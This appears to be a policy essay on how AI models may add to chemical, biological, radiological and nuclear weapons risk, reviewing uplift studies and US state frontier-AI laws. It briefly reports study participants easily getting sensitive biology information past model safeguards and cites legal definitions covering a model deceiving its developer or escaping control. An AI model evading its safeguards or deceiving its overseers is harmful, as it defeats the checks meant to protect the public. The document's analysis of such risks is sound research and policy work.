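# Governing AI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the limits of one state's law and the case for federal or international coordination

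## What AI adds to weapons risk, and why the level of government matters

A small group, or in the worst case one person, could kill or injure a very large number of people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A 2023 White House executive order called for evaluations of whether AI could make these weapons easier to produce (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). The leading AI companies now run such evaluations on their new models, and several US states require developers of the most powerful models to say how they assess and reduce the danger. Whether states are the right level of government to do this depends partly on how much an AI model adds to the danger, and partly on where the losses from an attack and the costs of preventing one would fall.

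### The four kinds of weapon, and why biology comes first

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon staff and outside weapons specialists, gives working definitions of the four weapon types. Chemical weapons harm people through a substance's toxic effect on the body. Biological weapons use living organisms, or the toxins they produce, to cause disease or death. Radiological weapons harm through radiation or contamination without a nuclear explosion, and nuclear weapons release the energy of fission or fusion.

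Most research on AI's weapons risk concerns biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's September model, gives severity as the reason for testing for biological risks ahead of chemical ones. A contagious agent can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped, so the harm does not depend on how much the attacker made.

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which governments guard closely and no chatbot can supply. Biological weapons require much the same equipment and supplies as ordinary biological research, which makes it hard, as Chan and colleagues point out, to tell misuse from useful work. Much of the protection in biology has therefore come from how few people know how to do the work, and AI could weaken that protection by providing the knowledge.

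A lack of motive has also protected people. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a non-profit on long-term risks, says that most people do not want to commit terrorism, and the article adds that those who do rarely have the expertise and resources. The worry is that AI could increase the number of people with both the motive and the means, even if it doesn't make more people want to commit terrorism.

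### From an answer to an attack

A person with a correct answer from an AI model is still a long way from having a weapon. They generally need knowledge of what to make and how, then materials and equipment, then the practical skill to do the work and notice when it has gone wrong, and finally a means of delivery that does not fail or get them caught.

Rules can act at each of these points, and different bodies control them. AI developers control what a model will answer and who may use it, so a law on developers can limit access to knowledge, and to skill to the extent that a model can coach someone through a procedure. Sellers control materials, for instance by screening orders for made-to-order DNA and RNA (synthesis screening). Police and intelligence services look for people preparing an attack, and health services limit the damage of one. RAND, an American research organisation, recommends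 several layers of defence, which Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* summarises as access restriction, precursor screening, misuse detection, and deterrence and response. RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough.

The value of AI to an attacker depends on how many steps of the attack it helps with. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* illustrates the sceptical case with a seven-step plan. If every step must succeed and each has a 50 percent chance, the plan succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. Olvera argues that AI helps substantially with planning, but that most of the remaining steps are physical work.

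If AI makes one of the seven steps certain and leaves the others at 50 percent, the chance of success rises from about 0.8 to about 1.6 percent. If it instead raises every step from 50 to 70 percent, the chance rises to about 8 percent, roughly ten times the original figure. Both calculations treat the steps as independent, which they probably are not, since someone competent at one is more likely to be competent at the next. The disagreement between optimists and pessimists is therefore largely about whether AI helps only with planning or teaches people to carry out every step.

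### How researchers measure uplift

Researchers try to measure "uplift", which is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of success compared with the same person using other available sources. A model that recites a textbook therefore gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word specifies neither the design of a study nor exactly what quantity the study estimates.

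The cheapest method is a knowledge test. The best-known example, the Virology Capabilities Test by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions on what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1 percent, according to OpenAI's report, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 percent. The model's score shows only how well it answers questions written by an expert. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices who took the test with the help of AI models scored 28 percent, while the latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 percent, which means that much of the models' knowledge did not reach the novices.

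In expert red-teaming, specialists try to extract dangerous help from a model, or plan a mock attack with it, and judge the results. This can reveal abilities that no fixed test covers, but without a comparison group it does not show how much the model added.

In randomised trials, researchers assign people by lot to work with or without AI and compare the results. Early trials found little difference. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain over the internet, and a RAND exercise in which teams with and without AI produced attack plans of similar viability. Those results concern models now several generations old. Trials are also slow. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the largest laboratory trial so far took a team of four more than a year. Its cost of $1.9 million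 was less of an obstacle than the time, and was comparable to the cost of building a good knowledge test.

### The laboratory evidence

That trial is the best single piece of evidence on whether AI helps beginners with physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran it for the non-profit Active Site in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the procedures. Three core tasks represented the steps a laboratory takes to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence,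 and graders did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI therefore gave no advantage on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

The more detailed results suggest some benefit from AI. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 percent, just short of statistical significance), and the difference was significant among those who attended nearly every session. They also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked. The researchers afterwards fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together, which estimated a gain of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and even somewhat worse performance with AI, but it makes a very large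 effect unlikely, at least for these models and these users.

The trial had too few successes to detect moderate effects. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that with some 76 people in each group and 6 percent succeeding, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would presumably make a real attempt harder. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

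The reason AI did not help matters more for policy than the headline number. Better models would make a difference if the obstacle was bad advice, but might not change much if it was tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by doing. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans that SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026, examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This makes the original result less reassuring, because part of the obstacle lay in the models and has been shrinking. A repeat of the trial might still come out the same, since a beginner can ruin a correct procedure.

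Jia, Bostock and Mak argue more broadly in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience was never a dependable defence, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial gives this some support. More than half of the people without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. However, nearly everyone failed the other core tasks, which is roughly what one would expect from Olvera's multiplication.

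Recent evidence also suggests that AI agents have a lasting weakness in choosing experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects, up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment, and asked the agents to choose. The best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. This kind of judgment matters more to someone trying to invent something than to someone copying a known procedure.

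### Evidence from desk work, and from the other three domains

The gains from AI are large on tasks that people can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI with SecureBio, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards. The sample was small (47 people with a scientific background and ten without), and participants knew whether they had AI, but those limits alone would be unlikely to account for an effect this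 large.

The two results are compatible. Chan and colleagues read the literature as showing that uplift exists, mainly in digital tasks, and they warn against comparing figures from such different kinds of studies. They add that people with basic university training may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask sharper questions and spot wrong answers. A trial of beginners is therefore weak evidence about the disaffected graduate student, who is arguably the more worrying case. The line between digital and physical work is also shifting. In one set of experiments they describe, a laboratory robot successfully assembled DNA by following instructions written by an AI model.

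Nearly all of this concerns biology. The Amazon study, unusually, covers all four domains, and its results complicate the usual ranking. Gupta and colleagues had 527 non-experts write plans for mock attacks. Some worked without AI, some used an unreleased model from the start, and some got the model only on the second day. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which had AI help. The study counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise a plan they already had.

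Only the radiological plans met that standard. Biology showed the least uplift of the four. The company then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a second round of testing the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades reflect expert opinion of written plans. The standard is also demanding, and a model that falls short of it could still be of some use to an attacker. Even so, the study is evidence against using biology as a proxy for the other three categories in a law or testing programme.

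### What the companies conclude about their own models

Developers have to judge how dangerous a model is before release, usually with less evidence than they would like. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model is "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole process without human intervention. The company rates GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical in biology and chemistry.

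The High rating rests on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Astra passed OpenAI's thresholds on three, but passed one of those only after its score was adjusted. OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer, so that a model is not judged to lack knowledge because it declined to answer. This raised Astra's score from 63 percent to 90, against a threshold of 80. On the fourth test, which covers published laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41 percent, or 45 after the same adjustment, below the threshold of 54. It also fell short on all four of the newer tests for the Critical level. OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary and says that further laboratory studies might change it. OpenAI took the same approach with its earlier product ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice.

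Anthropic uses similar thresholds. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop new weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

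Companies made these judgments about their own products, and outsiders have questioned how much evidence supports them. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic relied mostly on human experts' assessments of the model, that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of the evaluations, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With panels that small, different experts might have placed the model on the other side of the threshold.

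None of this evidence amounts to a record of real attacks. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen on its own. On the evidence so far, current models are a serious help with desk work, while their help with bench work was modest in 2025 and has probably grown by an unknown amount. That seems enough to justify some precaution, but it does not settle which government should require it.

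### Preemption, floors and ceilings

In the United States, both the states and the federal government can regulate AI developers, and valid federal law prevails where the two conflict. The displacement of state law by federal law is called "preemption", and Congress can choose how far it extends. A federal floor sets a minimum that every developer must meet and leaves states free to require more. A federal ceiling also displaces stricter state laws, so a developer who satisfies the federal rule need not meet further state requirements on the same subject. The scope depends on the statute's wording. For example, a statute could set a ceiling for model testing and leave states free to regulate laboratories. If Congress passes nothing on a subject, state laws generally stand, within the Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate trade.

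### Spillovers

The economic case for caring about the level of government starts with spillovers, the benefits and costs of a rule that fall outside the jurisdiction that made it. A safeguard on an AI model protects people wherever someone might have misused the model, and its costs fall on investors, workers and users who may live anywhere.

Let B be the benefit of a safeguard to the whole country and C its cost to the whole country. The country gains if B is greater than C. Now take a state whose residents receive a share s of the benefit and bear a share t of the cost. If its legislature counts only its own residents, it will adopt the safeguard when

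s × B > t × C

which is the same as asking whether B/C is greater than t/s. When the two shares are equal, the state makes the choice that the country would make. When they differ, it can go wrong in either direction.

As an illustration, a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $100 billion loss by half a percentage point has an expected benefit to the country of 0.005 × $100 billion, or $500 million. A state that would bear 11.5 percent of the loss, about California's share of the US population, counts only $57.5 million of that benefit. Its decision on the safeguard depends on its share of the cost, as the two invented cases below show.

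| | Many developers based in the state | Costs fall mostly elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| National benefit (B) | $500 million | $500 million |
| National cost (C) | $200 million | $900 million |
| State's share of benefit (s = 11.5%) | $57.5 million | $57.5 million |
| State's share of cost | $80 million (t = 40%) | $45 million (t = 5%) |
| State's decision | Reject | Adopt |
| Result for the country | Forgoes a net gain of $300 million | Suffers a net loss of $400 million |

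The state regulates too little in the first case, because most of the people it would protect live elsewhere, and too much in the second, because most of the people burdened by its rules live elsewhere. On its own, the model therefore does not support either side of the argument about preemption. A federal floor corrects underregulation but not overregulation. A ceiling can correct overregulation, but if Congress sets it too low, it locks in underregulation.

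Either case is plausible for AI. If developers would respond to a strict law by moving staff and investment elsewhere, the home state bears much of the loss. Other losses are spread more widely. Anthropic says that beneficial and harmful uses of biology are often difficult to tell apart, and that it wants to widen researchers' access to its model Fable 5 because the model can help them develop new medical treatments. When a safeguard blocks such legitimate research, patients everywhere eventually lose out, and a state legislature that considers only its own residents will underestimate the harm.

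The benefits, at least, clearly spill over to other states. Disease crosses state lines. Even a radiological attack, whose damage would stay mostly in one place, involves a spillover, because an attacker in any state can use a model that a company trained in California, and the target could be anywhere. Before an attack, each state can expect to contain only a share of the likely targets.

The uncertainty about uplift affects the half a percentage point in this calculation, which is an invented figure. No trial has measured anything like it. If the true figure were a tenth as large, the national benefit would be $50 million and the state's share $5.75 million, and a safeguard that looked worthwhile might not be. The state would still count only 11.5 cents of every dollar of benefit. Someone who thinks AI adds little to weapons risk therefore has a reason to want fewer rules from any government,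 but that belief doesn't change the mismatch between the state's interest and the country's.

The model leaves out that legislators sometimes care about people who cannot vote for them and may enjoy being the first to act. It also leaves out that a state may hold back in the hope that another will act, since a developer that changes its AI model to satisfy one state will often change it for everyone. The same inequality applies to Congress. If it counts only the benefits to Americans, it will undervalue a safeguard against a pandemic that would do most of its damage abroad, just as a state undervalues protection for the rest of the country.

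## The case for state law, and what the state laws require

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, the most powerful AI models, while three states have. Most supporters of state law argue from that fact rather than claiming that fifty legislatures are the ideal regulator of AI. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law in July 2026, he said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling because many of them were captive to special interests, Capitol News Illinois reported. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, takes a similar position, as do some state attorneys general and the 203 state lawmakers who signed a joint letter in June 2026.

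Federal rules may be slow to come. The Trump administration's June 2026 executive order set up only a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government early access to their models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want to regulate AI, but that a bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

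### Why states think they should act

In *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI*, Sanders (2026) bases the case for state law on the states' broad constitutional powers over public health and safety. Sanders argues that state governments were the first to develop standards for household chemicals, buildings and the electrical grid, and that people turn to state and local officials first when something goes wrong.

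This argument fits some uses of AI better than others. States already regulate hospitals, insurers and schools, so they can draw on that experience when those bodies adopt AI. They know much less about weapons, and they generally lack the classified information that would help them judge whether a model's advice would work. They still have a stake, since their hospitals and emergency services would have to deal with an attack.

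Market size provides an answer to the objection that a state can protect only its own residents. A developer usually trains one model and sells it across the country. If California makes the developer test that model and publish the results, people in every state get whatever protection the testing provides. Moving the company's headquarters would not help it avoid the rules. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's analysis, reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, which takes in practically every major developer in the world. (Whether the Constitution lets a state reach that far is a separate question.)

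Opponents reply that developers will face a patchwork of conflicting rules. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state AI bills as a sign of 50 states going in 50 directions. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* answers that most bills never become law and that most of the laws are not about private companies. States enacted 276 AI laws between 2023 and 2025, but only 33 regulate how private businesses develop or use AI. The count is a fair reply to Sacks, but one badly designed law in a large state could burden developers more than thirty harmless ones. For weapons risk, it matters more that the three frontier laws share most of their wording.

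CSIS adds that states can try out different rules and let Congress copy the ones that work. To some extent, states have already tested which rules can pass. The most demanding bills failed, and the ones that followed existing industry practice passed. States can also learn how much a rule costs and whether companies' reports are useful. They are unlikely to learn whether a rule prevents attacks, because these attacks are so rare that a state with a useless law would probably have the same record as a state with an excellent one.

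### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, also by Wiener, went much further than its present law. It would have placed duties on developers, companies that supply computing power, and auditors. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after strong opposition from industry. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

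Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took "trust but verify" as its guiding idea and endorsed no particular bill. The newsletter *AISN 63* summarises its near-term priorities as transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

California's *SB 53*, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, put those priorities into law. According to CSIS, legislators added a verification�requirement to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025, then removed it before the final text. They also dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on dangerous releases. They kept a size threshold, even though Newsom's stated objection to that bill was the size of the models it covered.

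### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes any further training the developer does on an earlier model. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties fall on large developers. Smaller ones must publish basic facts about a new model, report serious incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under it for breaking these rules.

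The law defines a **catastrophic risk** as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or its storage, use or release of the model, will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

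The statute doesn't define "expert-level assistance". The phrase seems to describe the quality of the help rather than the recipient's skill, so a model that coaches a beginner as well as a specialist would could qualify. The statute also makes an exception for information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This resembles the idea of uplift, but the exception concerns information rather than what people manage to do. A developer could argue that everything its model told a user is in some textbook. The state could reply that a textbook can't be used to diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph the way a model can.

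**Safety frameworks.** A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous, the safeguards it applies in response, its review of both before deciding to release a model, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could run without the company's safeguards). The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

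**Transparency reports.** When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and what else it did under its framework. The system cards that companies already publish with their models can serve this purpose. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

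**Incident reports.** Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only one of the four kinds of critical safety incident can occur before anyone is harmed, which is when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the stolen model had dangerous biological knowledge, its developer would therefore have no duty under this clause to tell the state until someone was hurt, when the report would be of little use for prevention. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident.

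**Whistleblowers.** The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or their superiors if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. If an employee sues and shows that such a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the employee who made a report monthly updates. People in other jobs must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

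**Penalties.** Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which may not exceed $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to it. Bad publicity is probably the larger deterrent, at least for companies that depend on customers' trust.

**Federal standards.** The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated standard meets the state's incident-reporting rules as long as it follows that standard, and violates state law if it doesn't. This option does not cover the framework or the transparency reports. Congress could still preempt those requirements, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

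### One case under SB 53

Suppose a large developer tests a new model before release and finds that beginners who use it are several times as likely to complete the steps towards a dangerous biological agent as beginners with only the internet. No trial has found an effect that large in laboratory work, but companies write their frameworks with this possibility in mind.

The developer should already have a published framework with a threshold for biological risk. If the framework commits the company to certain safeguards above that threshold, releasing the model without them would violate SB 53. If the framework promises only that senior managers will consider the risk, a meeting at which they do so and approve the release might be enough to comply. The law gives a company some incentive to write vague commitments, since it can incur a penalty for breaking a precise one.

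The company could also change the framework. SB 53 appears to allow it to raise the threshold, release the model, and publish the change and the reasons for it up to 30 days later. This would be embarrassing, and the transparency report would have to accurately describe what the company had done, but the law sets no minimum for the new threshold.

At this stage, the developer would probably not have to tell the state anything. The finding is not a critical safety incident, because nobody has come to harm. Large developers do send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of risks from their *internal* use of models, normally every three months, but a finding about what the public might do with the model after release does not obviously belong in them. A member of the safety team who considered the release dangerous could go to the attorney general with legal protection, and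 this may be the most likely way for the state to find out in advance.

If the company releases the model, it must publish its transparency report no later than the release, so outsiders may have no time to object beforehand. The report must summarize the uplift finding, though the company could leave out details that might help an attacker. If the company shelves the model, it need not publish a report, and other developers might never learn of a result that bears on their own models.

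A company that finds that its model provides serious uplift can release it without violating SB 53, as long as the company describes the uplift honestly and follows a framework that permits the release. The attorney general can seek a penalty for a missing report, a misleading statement or a broken commitment, and other laws, such as negligence law, still apply.

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That seems right about test methods, since a 2024 statute that specified how to measure biological uplift would by now require tests that every leading model passes easily. It's a weaker reason for leaving out any power to delay a release, because a legislature could give an agency that power without specifying the tests. SB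 1047 and the first version of New York's law would have prohibited some releases.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so that a first violation can cost a company $1 million instead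 of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which developers pay for. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with this office. The statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, so the requirement falls short of a licence. The office's power to make rules could matter more. The office may consider requiring developers to report or publish more safety information, so New York could conceivably demand notice of a dangerous test result without passing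 another law. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53.

Illinois went further than either state on verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on its findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

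| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that one occurred |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
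| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | The whole act, if the federal standard also requires audits |

For the developer that finds serious uplift, an Illinois auditor could read the full test results and check whether the company had applied the safeguards in its framework. This would make it much harder for the company to ignore an inconvenient commitment. But the auditor reports on compliance with the act, which in practice largely means compliance with the company's own framework. An auditor could find that a developer had followed its threshold perfectly without considering whether the threshold was too high. Because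 audits are yearly, the audit might also come months after the release.

It isn't clear who will do the audits. The Korea Times opinion column *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) points out that the act requires auditors to be competent but sets up no licence, register or disciplinary board for them. Accounting firms know how to check a company against a written standard but have little expertise in frontier models. Specialist AI evaluators have that expertise, but many have research relationships with the companies they would audit, and any with a financial interest in a developer could not audit it.

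New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement too. Negotiators removed it after months of talks that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois then adopted its requirement with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that at least the largest developers can accept one.

### Have the state laws become national rules?

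MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI supports the three state laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". Mondaq's analysis describes the approach in almost the same way, and gives the best evidence that the laws have changed what a company publishes. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework, which it had designed to match the requirements of all three states, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously.

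The argument from market size is strong for disclosure rules and model safeguards. A disclosure rule is unusually easy for one state to extend to the whole country, because a framework on a company's website is as visible in Texas as in California, and the company gains nothing by hiding it from Texans. Safeguards built into a model will usually reach everyone too, since maintaining a weaker version for other states would cost money and look very bad.

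It is harder to show that the laws changed what companies did. According to SB 53's own findings, the major developers had already begun to publish frameworks voluntarily, and the only problem noted was that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. Companies also published system cards before the law. That these documents exist in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that SB 53 worked. OpenAI's new framework is better evidence, because the company wrote it to fit the laws, but a company can change a document's headings to match a statute without changing how it tests its models.

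The laws have probably done more to keep companies from dropping existing safety practices than to make them adopt new ones. Before 2026, a developer under commercial pressure could quietly drop its framework. Now it would have to publicly justify a material change, and it could be penalized for ignoring the framework while it was in effect. This benefit is hard to observe because it would mainly consist of companies not weakening their commitments.

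MCNAIR, an independent reviewer, pointed out that some of Anthropic's judgments about Claude Mythos 5.1 relied on a small number of experts. State law does little to correct such weaknesses. SB 53 requires companies to publish a summary of their assessments, but it sets no minimum number of experts and requires no particular test. A company can therefore comply fully with little evidence, although the published summary gives outsiders something to criticise.

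California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first yearly summary of critical safety incidents by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because the definition of an incident is so narrow, the summary may well contain little, and an empty summary would be almost no evidence of whether models are safe.

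*Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that Illinois lawmakers were seeking a de facto national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. A cynical reading is that the companies want mild rules in three states, which they can then recommend to Congress, before anyone passes severe ones. A more generous reading is that they want safety rules that also bind their competitors. Both could be true. In either case, the national standard that has emerged requires companies to describe their safety practices and follow them, but does not set a level of safety.

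### How states coordinate, and what limits them

So far, states have coordinated mainly by copying one another's laws. The three laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, including the thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars and the phrase about expert-level assistance. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the laws appear to be intentionally coordinated. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

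Because the states have copied one another's laws, developers can mostly write one framework and one transparency report for all three, which keeps costs down. Where the laws differ, a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest requirements, which from 2028 will mean reports within 72 hours and a yearly audit. Each state can therefore raise the standard for the rest. But copying can also weaken a law. New York dropped its ban on certain releases and cut its maximum penalties by nine-tenths to match California.

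Coordination could in principle reduce the spillover problem. In the hypothetical example, a state with California's share of the population rejected a safeguard that would have benefited the country as a whole. California, New York and Illinois together have about 21 percent of the US population, so they would receive about $105 million of the $500 million benefit. If they bore 45 percent of the $200 million cost, or $90 million, adopting the safeguard would be in their common interest. But this works only if California's legislators count benefits to New Yorkers or New York offers something in return, and copying a statute does neither. Nearly four-fifths of the benefit would still go to people outside the three states.

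The laws do little to ensure that states share information with one another. California and Illinois authorise officials to pass incident reports to their own legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but neither law mentions the authorities of other states. New York's office may send reports to other governmental entities at its discretion. None of the three states has to warn the others. If a developer told California that someone had used its model to help prepare a biological attack, Illinois officials would have to rely on California or the federal government to pass on the report, or on the developer to report separately to Illinois.

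Attorneys general can fill some of this gap. They often investigate companies jointly in consumer cases, pooling staff and expertise, and could do the same with a developer that misled several states. But each can sue only under their own state's law, and one whose state has no frontier law would have to rely on general statutes about deception or public safety. Joint investigations also tend to follow a suspected violation, and they would not give the states a shared laboratory for testing models.

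The text the laws share may also diverge. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, while New York's office can make its own rules. Even if each change is sensible, developers could end up with three different sets of obligations.

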